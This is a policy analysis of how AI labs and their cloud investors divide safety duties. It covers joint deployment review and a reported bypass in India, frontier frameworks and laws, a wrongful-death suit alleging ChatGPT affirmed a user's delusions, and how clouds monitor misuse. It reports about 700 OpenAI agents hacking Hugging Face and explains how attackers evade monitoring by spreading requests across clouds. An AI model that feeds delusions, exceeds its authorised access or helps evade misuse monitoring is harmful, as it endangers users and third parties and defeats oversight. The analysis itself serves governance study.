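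None of this testimony led to a ruling on safety. The jury found that Musk had sued after the time limit of two to three years had passed, KTVU's *Live updates* reports. It did not have to decide whether Altman had misled Murati or whether Microsoft had broken a rule in India. Before the trial, though, the court unsealed thousands of pages of evidence, including partial depositions from Altman, Murati, Toner, McCauley and Nadella, according to the newsletter Sources.

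### Enforcing the approval rule

In these accounts, the joint board's approval mattered when somebody insisted on it. Toner asked for documents, and Murati called a lawyer. Both were senior and doubted Altman enough to check what he told them. Nobody seems to have done the same for the test in India until it was too late.

Microsoft already had the model, so it could begin the test without any action by OpenAI. If Hilton is right that OpenAI then ignored the breach, Microsoft also faced no consequences for skipping the review. OpenAI described the approval rule to the UK government about eleven months after Microsoft had reportedly broken it.

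The companies could have made the rule harder to avoid. OpenAI could have withheld each new model's weights until the joint board recorded its approval, which would have prevented the India test. The board could also have reported its decisions directly to OpenAI's directors, who would then have known which GPT-4 features it had approved. If the board itself had decided which models crossed the threshold, Altman's claim about the lawyers would not have mattered. These changes would have slowed some launches, and Microsoft might have objected to waiting for a model it had helped pay for.

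These episodes offer some encouragement to supporters of joint review. The panel apparently withheld approval from the most controversial GPT-4 features, and Murati thought a review of GPT-4 Turbo was worth insisting on. A panel that approved everything would have given Altman less reason to misdescribe its decisions, if he did, and Murati less reason to involve it.

We also can't infer from a few known failures how often the board worked. When a review goes normally, nobody leaks it to a reporter or puts it in a memo about the chief executive. Microsoft mentioned "several" reviewed models but gave no number. If Microsoft had skipped review for one launch, that would be a third of launches if the board had reviewed two others, but one in eleven if it had reviewed ten.

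The number of bypasses could also be higher than reported. McCauley learned about India from a passing remark, and even the directors depended on what executives chose to tell them. Finding out how often the rule was followed would require a list of every model that crossed the threshold, with the dates when the board made its decision and when users first got access.

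## Whose safety rules cover a lab's model in an investor's product

Microsoft can put an OpenAI model into Copilot, its AI assistant, and sell the result under its own name. Both companies have a safety framework. If Microsoft's framework covers the model, Microsoft has promised to check it for severe dangers, whatever OpenAI found. Otherwise, the public relies on OpenAI's promise under its own framework and on Microsoft's ordinary product checks.

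Microsoft reportedly did not always wait for the joint Deployment Safety Board, so what each company has promised to do on its own matters.

### Microsoft's framework in 2025 and 2026

Microsoft published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in February 2025, after it and 15 other AI companies had made voluntary safety commitments in May 2024. Under the framework, Microsoft first screens a model with a "leading indicator assessment", which tests it on hard benchmarks for general abilities such as scientific reasoning, planning and software engineering. If the model has frontier capabilities, Microsoft then assesses particular dangers in more depth, such as whether the model could help someone build a biological weapon.

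Microsoft rates each danger low, medium, high or critical. A model rated high or critical needs more safeguards and another assessment, and Microsoft promises to pause development and deployment if it can't reduce the risk. Executives in charge of Microsoft's AI governance, or their delegates, decide whether to release the model.

A model goes through none of this unless it qualifies for the screening test, and Microsoft changed the qualifying rule in February 2026.

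The 2025 version of Microsoft's framework covered any model that its teams were optimizing for frontier capabilities, or that Microsoft "otherwise expects may have frontier capabilities". It defined frontier capabilities as performing much better than the best existing models in one general ability, or better than them in most general abilities. A model that only equaled the best existing models would not have met this definition. The framework also covered any model whose initial training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

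Microsoft's 2026 version covers "any model that is in scope for frontier model requirements under applicable laws". It lists the EU AI Act, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and New York's RAISE Act as examples. It also covers some models that Microsoft has heavily fine-tuned.

This could extend coverage to smaller models. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of Microsoft's old threshold. Suppose Microsoft trained a model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations and expected it to be good but not better than its rivals. The 2025 version would not have covered that model, but the 2026 version does if Microsoft offers it in Europe.

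Microsoft also made the framework stricter by adding two dangers, loss of human control and harmful manipulation, though it is still working out how to test for them and how much risk to accept. It loosened at least one requirement. It now repeats the deeper assessment only after a material change to the model's risks, rather than at least every six months, although it still repeats the screening test every six months.

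### Does the framework cover an OpenAI model in Copilot?

If OpenAI trains a model with well over 10²⁶ operations and Microsoft puts it into Copilot without retraining it, the 2026 framework, read literally, requires Microsoft to screen that model. The model is in scope for frontier laws, and the rule applies to "any model", with no exception for those that another company trained.

Most of the surrounding text suggests that the framework doesn't cover every third-party frontier model Microsoft uses. Microsoft describes the framework as monitoring "Microsoft's most capable AI models". Some of the screening happens during initial training, when Microsoft could test an OpenAI model only with OpenAI's help. Microsoft also has a special rule for heavily fine-tuned third-party models, which it would hardly need if the framework already covered all the third-party frontier models it used.

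Microsoft states the framework's scope most plainly in an appendix, where it writes in the entries on loss of control and harmful manipulation that the framework "governs first party frontier model development at Microsoft", meaning development of Microsoft's own models. The part of the framework that sets out which models to screen does not use the phrase "first party".

The reference to laws doesn't settle the question either. These laws put most of their duties on the company that developed the model, so an OpenAI model is covered by requirements that OpenAI has to meet. Microsoft probably meant only models for which Microsoft itself has legal duties, which would fit the appendix, but it could have made this clear in one sentence.

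Microsoft's framework may never have covered OpenAI's models, even before the 2026 revision. The 2025 version also described its subject as Microsoft's most advanced models, and it was as vague as the 2026 version about who had to have trained a model that passed the 10²⁶ mark. In its list of changes, Microsoft says it aligned the framework's scope with regulation and doesn't mention partner labs.

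Microsoft's framework rates a model's autonomy as high if the model can complete a range of tasks that would take a person several days and correct complex errors along the way, or if it can do the vast majority of coding tasks as well as an expert. If the framework covers OpenAI's models, Microsoft has to review any that meet either threshold and add safeguards before putting them into Copilot. If it doesn't, OpenAI alone decides how to respond to those abilities, under thresholds that may differ from Microsoft's.

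### What this leaves to OpenAI and to Microsoft's general program

On the narrower reading, OpenAI judges whether a model's severe risks are acceptable, but that judgment may depend on safeguards outside the model. Suppose OpenAI finds that a model could help with serious cyberattacks, but accepts the risk because a filter in ChatGPT blocks the dangerous requests. Microsoft can run the model itself, but the weights it licenses do not include the filter, so it would have to install the same filter or build one as good. OpenAI's framework does not mention Microsoft or make anyone responsible for checking that it has done so.

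Microsoft's general AI program covers the rest. Microsoft says it evaluates frontier models, other models and AI systems for a broader set of risks and reduces the overall risk to "an appropriate level". The program's scope is also ambiguous. In one passage, Microsoft describes it as applying to all models and systems "developed and deployed by Microsoft", which could mean that Microsoft must do both or that either is enough. In another, it mentions only models that it develops.

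Copilot is clearly a Microsoft system, so the program must cover at least the product. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report*, the company's Responsible AI Standard now has separate chapters for developers and deployers, and separate requirements for models, platform services and applications. When Microsoft puts an unmodified OpenAI model into Copilot, it presumably acts as a deployer, and OpenAI as the developer.

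This division works less well for severe dangers than for risks that depend on the product, because the general program lacks the framework's published thresholds and its promise to pause. "An appropriate level" could be very strict or quite lenient.

Microsoft makes other promises that apply whichever company trained the model, but they concern different problems. In its guidance on AI assurance, Microsoft says it is responsible for secure and trustworthy services across its cloud, and it describes practices such as threat modeling, which means working out in advance how someone might attack a system. These practices protect the service from attackers but don't show whether the model would help a customer attack someone else. Microsoft also forbids customers to use its generative AI services to harm people, but a company can forbid a use without having tested how much a model would help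 with it.

### The fine-tuning rule

Microsoft's framework clearly covers another company's model when Microsoft fine-tunes it heavily enough. Microsoft runs the screening test if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original model. If Microsoft doesn't know that figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴.

Suppose OpenAI spent 6 × 10²⁵ operations on a base model, and Microsoft fine-tunes it with 5 × 10²⁴. If Microsoft knows OpenAI's figure, the trigger is 2 × 10²⁵. Its fine-tuning is a quarter of that, so Microsoft doesn't have to screen the model under this rule. If Microsoft doesn't know the figure, the trigger is lower. The same fine-tuning is then one and a half times the trigger, so Microsoft has to screen the model.

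| Operations used for the base model | Trigger | Fine-tuning with 5 × 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | About 3.3 × 10²⁴ | In scope |
| 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 5 × 10²⁴ | Out of scope, because it equals the trigger without exceeding it |
| 6 × 10²⁵ | 2 × 10²⁵ | Out of scope |
| Unknown | About 3.3 × 10²⁴ | In scope |

The default is cautious because it treats an unknown model as a fairly small one that fine-tuning could change a lot. Oddly, though, Microsoft can avoid a test by learning how much computing the lab used. Microsoft has supplied much of OpenAI's computing power, so it may well know OpenAI's figures, but it is less likely to know Anthropic's.

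Because the trigger is proportional, Microsoft can also make larger changes to larger models before the fine-tuning rule applies. For a base model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, the rule applies only above 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold California's law sets for a whole frontier model.

The amount of computing is a poor guide to some dangers, because training a model to stop refusing harmful requests takes far less of it than training the model to reason. Microsoft partly deals with this by repeating its deeper assessment when fine-tuning might affect a dangerous capability, however little computing the fine-tuning uses. But it does this only for models that have already had such an assessment, which would exclude an OpenAI model that Microsoft never assessed.

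The framework also doesn't specify how to count several rounds of fine-tuning. If a base model took 6 × 10²⁵ operations to train, two fine-tuning rounds of 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations each would individually stay below the trigger, but their total would exceed it by half.

Microsoft probably took the rule from guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025. The Commission uses the same fraction, and the same default for models with systemic risk, to decide when a company that modifies a model becomes legally responsible for the modified version. This would explain why the rule is better for assigning legal duties than for finding dangerous models.

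### A code for Microsoft's own models

In September 2026 Microsoft's AI division published a draft code, the *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* (2026), for the MAI models, which Microsoft trains itself. The code covers how models should behave, while the *Frontier Governance Framework* covers testing and release. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026), a Reuters report, the models must never resist correction or shutdown and must communicate in ways people can understand. Under the code, a model that breaks the rules to finish its task has failed.

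The draft is much clearer about partner models than the framework is. Hennis (2026), in *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second*, reports that the draft's glossary covers MAI models even when other companies deploy them. The glossary excludes other models that Microsoft only uses or hosts.

One Microsoft product can therefore follow different rules from one request to the next. GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's assistant for programmers, includes MAI-Code-1.1-Flash. If that model handles a request, the draft code sets out how it should act. If the next request goes to an OpenAI model, OpenAI's rules apply, and the programmer may not notice the change. Hennis advises businesses to ask their suppliers which family of models each feature uses.

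Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, told Reuters that safety discussions were urgent because about 700 OpenAI agents had hacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July. He called the hack a warning shot and wanted the labs to coordinate. But his own code would not apply to OpenAI's agents, even inside a Microsoft product.

Microsoft has a reasonable explanation for the limit. Suleyman said Microsoft would use the code to train its models, and a company has the most control over models it trains from the start. Microsoft's license might let it retrain OpenAI's models to follow the code, but that would take a lot of work and could undo some of OpenAI's safety training.

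The draft doesn't yet protect users of MAI models either. Hennis reports that Microsoft is not using it for training today and plans a revised version toward the end of the year. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, describes a 37-page document meant to guide development in 2027 and beyond. In the draft, Microsoft calls it a "north star", not a guarantee of how models perform now. The draft doesn't change duties under laws and contracts.

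### Amazon and Google also write rules for their own models

Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework, first published in February 2025, covers only frontier models that Amazon has developed, such as its Nova models. Amazon promises not to deploy these models if they exceed certain risk thresholds without appropriate safeguards. The thresholds concern weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Anthropic develops Claude, so Claude falls under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy instead, even when Amazon sells it through Bedrock.

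Amazon's researchers tested the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5, and Amazon took the results to the government. This went beyond what Amazon's framework requires. But customers can't count on voluntary tests, because Amazon can stop them at any time without breaking a promise.

Google DeepMind, the Google division that builds Gemini, writes Google's Frontier Safety Framework. It sets critical capability levels, the points at which a model could cause severe harm without further protection. A September 2025 revision added harmful manipulation to the dangers it covers. The framework's commitments concern the testing and protection of Google's own models, although it describes the dangers in terms of foundation models in general. It has no procedure for approving another lab's model, such as Claude, on Google's cloud.

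A promise to protect Gemini's weights doesn't cover Claude's. This gap matters more for Google and Amazon than for an ordinary reseller, because Claude runs in their data centers and they have some control over whether a thief could get at its weights. Anthropic has its own security rules and presumably imposes some of them on them by contract, but outsiders can't tell from the investors' frameworks whether it does.

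### Who has legal duties in Europe

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models apply to the "provider", a company that develops a model, or has one developed, and puts it on the European market under its own name. Anthropic and OpenAI are normally the providers of their own models, even when a customer buys Claude from Amazon or gets OpenAI's models through Microsoft.

The provider must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. It must also tell companies that build on the model enough about its abilities and limits for them to meet their own duties. If the model poses a systemic risk, the provider must test it, including by trying to make it fail, and reduce the risks it finds. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

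Microsoft is a provider too, but of Copilot, which the Act treats as an AI system separate from the model inside it. That gives Microsoft duties for the system. It generally has to design Copilot so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. The Act sets much heavier duties for systems with high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants. (It reserves the word "deployer" for an organization that uses a system in its work, such as a bank whose staff use Copilot.)

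A company that only resells access to another company's model has fewer duties under the Act. The Act's duties for distributors apply to AI systems, mainly high-risk ones, and it has no similar set for distributors of models.

An investor can become the provider of a model that a lab trained in two main ways. It can fine-tune the model using more than a third of the computing used for the original training, the threshold in the Commission's guidelines. Or it can put the model into a European product after the lab has clearly ruled out its use there. In the first case, the investor's duties as provider cover only its changes. The guidelines don't bind courts, but they show how the Commission intends to enforce the Act.

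### Who has legal duties in California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, applies to "frontier developers". A frontier model is one whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is a company that trained or began training such a model, using at least that much computing itself. If Microsoft added 5 × 10²⁴ operations to an OpenAI model that already exceeded the threshold, the result would be a frontier model, but that would not make Microsoft a frontier developer.

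A frontier developer must publish a report on each new frontier model by the time it deploys the model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish and follow a safety framework. The state can seek up to $1 million for a violation.

Under the law, a developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to another company for use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. If OpenAI gave Microsoft a new model for Copilot a month before putting it into ChatGPT, OpenAI would apparently have to publish its report when Microsoft got the model. If Microsoft took the model only for evaluation and then tried it out on the public, as it reportedly did in India in 2022, it would be harder to tell who had broken the law, because the reporting duty belongs to OpenAI.

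New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025, and amendments then made it similar to California's law, including in who it regulates. It gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California usually allows 15 days.

Neither state's law gives a company these duties just because it sells a frontier model, builds a product on one, or owns shares in the developer. California counts the revenue of companies under common control when it decides which developers are large, but Microsoft's stake of about 27 percent in OpenAI would not ordinarily amount to control. The argument that an investor "initiated" a training run by paying for it looks weak, because the duties also depend on who used the computing power, and OpenAI used it even if Microsoft owned the machines.

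So the three laws leave the main duties for severe risks with the lab, as the investors' frameworks mostly do. A contract could require Microsoft or Amazon to do more. As Hennis points out, responsibilities shift between companies according to their roles and contracts, which a published statement of values doesn't change.

The weakness of this arrangement is that a lab's report describes the model as the lab tested it, but Microsoft may give the model new tools and access to millions of people's files without having to publish its own frontier safety report.

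### The lawsuit over the killing of Suzanne Adams

The state frontier laws are about catastrophes. California's covers incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage. People who believe a model harmed one family have to rely mainly on older law, such as negligence and product liability. One such case concerns whether Microsoft shares responsibility for ChatGPT, which OpenAI built and sold.

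Suzanne Adams, 83, lived in Greenwich, Connecticut, with her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg. Police said he killed her and then himself in August 2025, according to Fortune (2025). On December 11 the bank acting as her executor sued OpenAI, Sam Altman and Microsoft in San Francisco Superior Court. The case is titled *First County Bank v. OpenAI Foundation*, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI hit with another wrongful death suit* (2025). It was the first suit against an AI company to allege harm to a third party, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Microsoft, Sam Altman sued for wrongful death in murder-suicide case* (2025).

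Courthouse News' *Bank sues OpenAI over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT conversations* (2025) describes the bank's complaint, which alleges that ChatGPT accepted and elaborated on Soelberg's delusions over several months. When a blinking printer disturbed him, ChatGPT allegedly told him that it was a surveillance device and that his mother knew what it was for. The bank blames a defective design and a failure to warn users. It also alleges that Altman overruled his safety team to bring GPT-4o, the model involved, to market early.

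The bank alleges that Microsoft approved the 2024 release of a more dangerous version of ChatGPT "despite knowing safety testing had been truncated", as quoted by Fortune. If the bank can prove this, Microsoft not only supplied money and computers but also had some say over the release and knew of a reason to delay it.

Other suits also allege that OpenAI squeezed months of planned tests into one week, according to IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing*. Altman allegedly moved GPT-4o's launch to May 13, 2024, after learning that Google would present its Gemini model the next day. Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) makes a similar allegation about the testing. It describes Microsoft as powering OpenAI's operations, but names only OpenAI's companies and Altman as defendants.

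Some evidence for the haste comes from outside the lawsuits. IBTimes UK reports that OpenAI's preparedness team, which tests for severe risks, later acknowledged that the process had been rushed. OpenAI told The Washington Post in July 2024 that the launch had been stressful for its staff but that it had not cut corners on safety. Both could be true if the team finished every planned test in much less time than it wanted.

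This evidence concerns OpenAI, so the bank still has to show what Microsoft knew and did. The Deployment Safety Board would have been an obvious place for Microsoft to approve GPT-4o, and a dated record of the board's decision could help either side. Microsoft may have approved the model only for its own products, which would connect the company less closely to ChatGPT.

Even if Microsoft knew that OpenAI had shortened the tests, the bank would still have to connect the shortened tests to the killing. Another two months of testing whether the model would help with weapons or cyberattacks might not have revealed how it would treat a delusional person over hundreds of conversations. Soelberg's conversations also took place long after the launch, which gave OpenAI time to change ChatGPT and to notice problems in use. The bank's claims about the design and the lack of warnings depend less on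 that one week of testing.

OpenAI called the deaths "an incredibly heartbreaking situation" and said it would review the filings. It said it was also continuing to train ChatGPT to recognize distress, calm conversations and direct people to real-world support. Fortune reported that Microsoft did not immediately comment. Microsoft would probably argue that it did not design ChatGPT or run it for Soelberg, and that funding a company doesn't create a duty to everyone its products might harm.

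A ruling against Microsoft could discourage investors from taking part in joint review if it made them liable for approving a lab's model but not for staying out of the decision. A court could reduce that effect by also holding investors responsible for risks they knew about and could have prevented without a formal vote.

OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss or pause a separate suit by Soelberg's estate because the Adams suit was already under way. Judge Richard Seeborg refused on April 13, 2026, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. He reasoned that whether ChatGPT helped cause Soelberg's suicide was a different question from whether it helped cause his mother's death. He did not decide whether either allegation was true.

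The Adams suit later joined about a dozen others in a coordinated proceeding, according to the same report. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reports that a San Francisco judge approved coordinating 12 suits in February and paused them until a trial judge took over. Tech Justice Law Project's *Case Update* says the cases, from several California counties, share questions of law and fact.

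By late July there were about two dozen suits, and plaintiffs' lawyers told the court there could soon be 50 or more. *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026) reports that the judge was only beginning to plan litigation that could last for years. The allegation that Microsoft knowingly approved an undertested model was still unproven.

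## Who watches for misuse when a cloud company sells a lab's model

The frontier laws and the companies' frameworks leave the lab to manage most severe risks, but the lab may never see the requests customers send to its model through another company's cloud.

Suppose a thief steals an insurance company employee's login and uses the company's account to ask a model for help breaking into a hospital's network. A filter may block the request. If it doesn't, catching the thief depends on whether anyone keeps a record of the request, who may read it, and who can close the account.

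### The labs' own services

Anthropic applies its strictest rules to "covered models", which are capable enough to need extra safeguards. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists Fable 5, Mythos 5 and their successors up to version 5.2. When someone uses Fable through Anthropic's own service, classifiers check each request as it arrives. Anthropic then keeps the request and the answer for at least 30 days and runs further automated checks on them.

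Anthropic's employees can't normally read these records. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, a small group of approved reviewers can open a conversation when, for instance, the automated systems have flagged it. The system records each access in a log the reviewers can't alter. PYMNTS's *Microsoft Balks at Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Data Retention Policy* gives a two-year limit on keeping flagged material.

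Many businesses used to have zero data retention, meaning the provider keeps neither the request nor the answer after replying. Anthropic doesn't normally allow this for covered models, though eligible customers can still have it with older versions of Claude. It has given some customers a temporary exemption for Fable. The classifiers still check an exempt customer's requests, but investigators have no stored conversations to search afterwards.

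OpenAI made the opposite choice. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (August 2026), it promised to keep offering zero data retention to eligible businesses that connect their software to its models. OpenAI's staff can't read these customers' requests, even when an automated system flags them, except for images that may show child sexual abuse. The systems OpenAI already had for these customers judge each interaction separately, so they might catch a request for help breaking into a hospital's computers but could miss the same plan split into ten ordinary-looking programming questions.

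### Microsoft's Azure

Microsoft watches for misuse of OpenAI models on Azure. It filters requests and answers in real time and looks for signs of repeated abuse. When it finds them, it may select a sample for review, first by another AI model and then, if necessary, by Microsoft employees. It can also suspend the customer. OpenAI doesn't receive the requests or answers, and the models on Azure don't connect to any service that OpenAI runs.

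Some large customers can apply for an exemption that ends both the storage and the human review. Microsoft may keep running automated checks, and if these find severe or repeated abuse, it may ask the customer to accept human review again. Microsoft warns that it may detect abuse less accurately without human reviewers. An insurer might want the exemption to protect its clients' medical records, but the exemption would also make the thief harder to catch.

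These rules may not be complete for OpenAI's newest models. The last change Microsoft lists to the rules is from October 2025, before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Microsoft first offered Astra through a limited-access program. Microsoft's launch post mentions content filtering and monitoring tools, but not who stores or reads flagged requests.

Microsoft says that Anthropic operates the Claude models sold through Azure and processes the data, and customers agree to Anthropic's terms. InfoQ (2026), citing Microsoft's documentation, reports that the safeguards can send flagged content to Anthropic's trust and safety team even when a customer chooses to have Claude hosted on Azure. InfoQ also quotes a Reddit user who works with Dutch financial firms as saying that one big bank forbids Claude on Azure because of how it handles data.

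If a thief used one Azure account to send half of their questions to an OpenAI model and the other half to Claude, a different company would look at each half.

### Amazon's Bedrock

Amazon at first required Bedrock customers who used Claude Fable 5 to share their requests and the model's answers with Anthropic. When the model launched in June, InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic would keep this data for 30 days and have people review it. With earlier Claude models on Bedrock, the data had stayed with Amazon.

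Amazon has since taken over the job. AWS's *Data retention*, a guide from Amazon's cloud business, explains that Amazon now keeps Fable requests for up to 30 days and may review them, but doesn't share them with Anthropic. A customer who won't accept human review can't use Fable without an exemption. Amazon says it reviews requests only for models whose makers demand it, so Anthropic requires this check but leaves Amazon to carry it out. (The Claude Platform follows Anthropic's own rules, even for customers who buy it through Amazon.)

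Amazon stores much less for OpenAI's models. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, it keeps only the requests that a classifier flags, for up to 30 days, and checks them automatically. If the thief's first nine requests look innocent and the tenth sets off the classifier, Amazon keeps only the tenth. With Fable, it would have all ten, so an investigator could see how the attack developed.

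Amazon doesn't share these records with OpenAI either, but OpenAI controls who can use some of its riskiest models. Customers must enroll in OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber program before they can use GPT-5.6 Cyber on Bedrock (AWS, 2026). So OpenAI vets these customers, and Amazon monitors what they do afterwards.

When Amazon suspects abuse, it may email the account holder to ask for an explanation. It can suspend a customer who breaks the rules or doesn't answer. If someone stole the login, the insurer might learn of the theft from that email.

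### Google's cloud

Google sells other labs' models through its Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, formerly Vertex AI. It has special rules for what it calls Advanced AI, which includes Fable, Mythos and OpenAI's Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna models. Google Cloud logs all requests to these models and all their answers, and keeps the logs for up to 30 days. Authorized Google employees may read flagged requests and contact the customer, and Google can suspend a customer who doesn't fix the problem. So by default, Google keeps a fuller record of how people use OpenAI's models than Amazon does.

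What Google tells the labs is harder to work out. In its current rules, Google writes that "Google and Model Providers" use automated tools to investigate the logged data, while an earlier version mentioned only Google. Both versions require customers of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to share their data with Anthropic, yet Anthropic tells customers that the retained data stays in Google's cloud. Google Cloud's *Advanced AI Safety Addendum*, the contract that customers accept, lets Google store and review the data and doesn't mention giving it to a lab.

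Google may have forgotten to delete an old requirement. Amazon had a similar one and dropped it, and Google's sentence about sharing doesn't mention the later versions of Fable. Or Anthropic may run its own tools inside Google's cloud, so that it can analyze the data without taking it out. A bank would have to ask to find out whether Anthropic can see its requests.

The labs also have a say in exemptions. A customer who wants zero retention for OpenAI's flagship models on Google's cloud needs OpenAI's approval, even if OpenAI has already approved it for the customer on its own service, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*. Amazon also consults the lab about exemptions. Its current exemption for Fable is open to customers who qualify for a new Anthropic monitoring program and lasts until December 31, 2026.

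| Service and model | What the company keeps by default | Whose staff may read flagged requests | Does the lab get the content? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own, Fable | Everything, for at least 30 days | Anthropic's | Yes |
| OpenAI's own, with zero retention | Nothing, except images flagged as possible child abuse | Nobody's, with the same exception | No, with the same exception |
| Azure, OpenAI models | Samples for human review | Microsoft's | No |
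| Azure, Fable | Everything, for at least 30 days | Anthropic's | Yes, at least when flagged |
| Bedrock, OpenAI models | Flagged requests, for up to 30 days | Amazon describes only automated checks | No |
| Bedrock, Fable | Everything, for up to 30 days | Amazon's | No |
| Google, OpenAI's flagship models | Everything, for up to 30 days | Google's | Unclear |
| Google, Fable | Everything, for up to 30 days | Google's | Google and Anthropic give different answers |

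### Privacy against detection

Anthropic keeps records because some attacks are visible only across many requests. An attacker may send hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden question, hoping that one gets through. An espionage or extortion campaign may involve many small tasks, none of them alarming on its own. A company that deletes each request after answering it can't connect the requests later.

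Businesses have good reasons to object. Banks, hospitals and law firms hold information that they have promised, or are legally bound, to protect. If a lab stores it, they may have to change contracts and notify their own customers. Anthropic predicted that the policy "will be unpopular with customers", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*. It also thought it could lose business, especially if its competitors didn't do the same. OpenAI announced about a week later that it would keep zero data retention.

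Both labs are now trying to find patterns of misuse without reading their customers' data. OpenAI's system, Private Safety Processing, uses automated tools to look for patterns across related requests. The requests stay either on the customer's infrastructure or on OpenAI's, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. OpenAI learns the type and severity of suspected misuse and can use this to decide whether to act against the customer. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was testing the system with early customers.

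Anthropic's version is Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the monitoring program behind Amazon's exemption. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that a customer can keep the monitoring data in its own cloud account. Anthropic's automated systems search a rolling window of this data for signs of serious misuse, such as work on cyberattacks or the use of stolen logins, and alert the customer directly, so nobody at Anthropic has to read the data. Anthropic plans to support the system on Bedrock and on Google's and Microsoft's platforms. OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention other companies' clouds.

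Either system should work well against the thief at the insurer, because the insurer's security staff would get the alert, read the requests, and ask the employee whether they wrote them. Both systems would work less well if the customer were the attacker, because the alert would go to the attacker. OpenAI would still receive its limited signal, and Anthropic would still have its real-time classifiers. Anthropic also decides which organizations are eligible, so a criminal's shell company may struggle to get access.

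An attacker can use several clouds at once. Suppose each service investigates after 20 suspicious requests in a month, and the attacker sends 15 to an OpenAI model through each of four services: OpenAI's own, Azure, Bedrock and Google's. That makes 60 requests, but no single service receives enough to investigate. Anthropic might do better with Claude, because it also operates the model on Azure. It could count 30 requests and investigate if it realized that the two accounts belonged to the same person, but it still wouldn't have the 15 on Bedrock.

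The companies could close much of this gap without sharing customers' conversations. A cloud company could send the lab a description of the attack, or the payment details and internet addresses of an account it has suspended. But a mistaken suspicion on one cloud could get an innocent business suspended on all of them, and Google would be passing information about its customers to a lab that competes with it.

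### Whether the strictest safeguards apply on every cloud

Anthropic says its policies for covered models "follow the model" onto other companies' clouds. This appears to be true of the real-time classifiers and the acceptable-use rules, but it is only partly true of human review, because Amazon's staff now do on Bedrock what Anthropic's staff do on Anthropic's own service. Amazon's reviewers may be just as good, and they know more about Amazon's customers. But Anthropic's reviewers see misuse of Claude from several places and may recognize a technique that Amazon's reviewers have never seen.

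OpenAI applies its strictest safeguards to Astra, its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework. This means Astra, with the right tools, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. AWS's *Take on your most ambitious work with GPT-6 Astra on Amazon Bedrock* says that automated safeguards inside Bedrock watch for misuse in real time and can stop it, so customers there get at least this protection.

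OpenAI also watches for misaligned behavior by the model itself. OpenAI says in its *Safety overview* (2026), a summary of the full system card, that it has added this monitoring whenever Astra uses tools in "our external deployment". The phrase could cover Astra everywhere or only on the services that OpenAI runs. The difference matters to a business that gives an Astra agent access to its files through Azure or Bedrock, because no filter on the user's requests will catch an agent that goes wrong while doing a harmless task.

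### Documented gaps and inferred ones

The cloud companies themselves confirm some of these gaps. Microsoft states that OpenAI doesn't get the content of requests on Azure, and Amazon states that it doesn't share such content with any lab, so OpenAI can't search those conversations for an attacker.

The claim that the companies don't warn each other is only an inference. Amazon could keep every conversation private and still tell Anthropic that it had suspended someone for trying to build a cyberattack. The companies may do this under confidential agreements, because explaining the process publicly could help attackers. A customer suspended on Bedrock might therefore be able to open an account on Azure the next day and continue, but this has not been established.

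Actual cases would be more useful evidence than the rules. Anthropic wrote in September that it had seen "substantial evidence" of attempted misuse of AI models in recent months, including fraud, sophisticated cyberattacks and the theft of business customers' logins. Its announcement doesn't specify which clouds the attackers used, whether a cloud company or a lab noticed them first, or whether either told the other. With those details, one could begin to judge whether Amazon's reviewers catch what Anthropic's would have caught.

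## Whether the same safety work is counted twice

Double counting should be easier to find than gaps in monitoring, because it requires two companies to report the same work. Gaps are hard to prove because no one reports work that wasn't done.

Suppose OpenAI tests a new model and Microsoft then sells it on Azure. If both companies list OpenAI's test as their own separate work, they have counted it twice.

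Microsoft could instead test the same model itself. The two lists might look much the same, but they would describe two separate tests, and the repetition could be useful.

Microsoft could instead read OpenAI's results, decide they are good enough, and run no test of its own. This is often sensible, and it misleads people only if Microsoft presents OpenAI's test as its own check.

To tell these cases apart, an outsider needs to know who ran each test, whether both companies report it, and whether each acknowledges the other's part. If both companies describe a project as joint, their reports are honest, but a careless reader can still count the project twice.

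### Two illustrations with invented numbers

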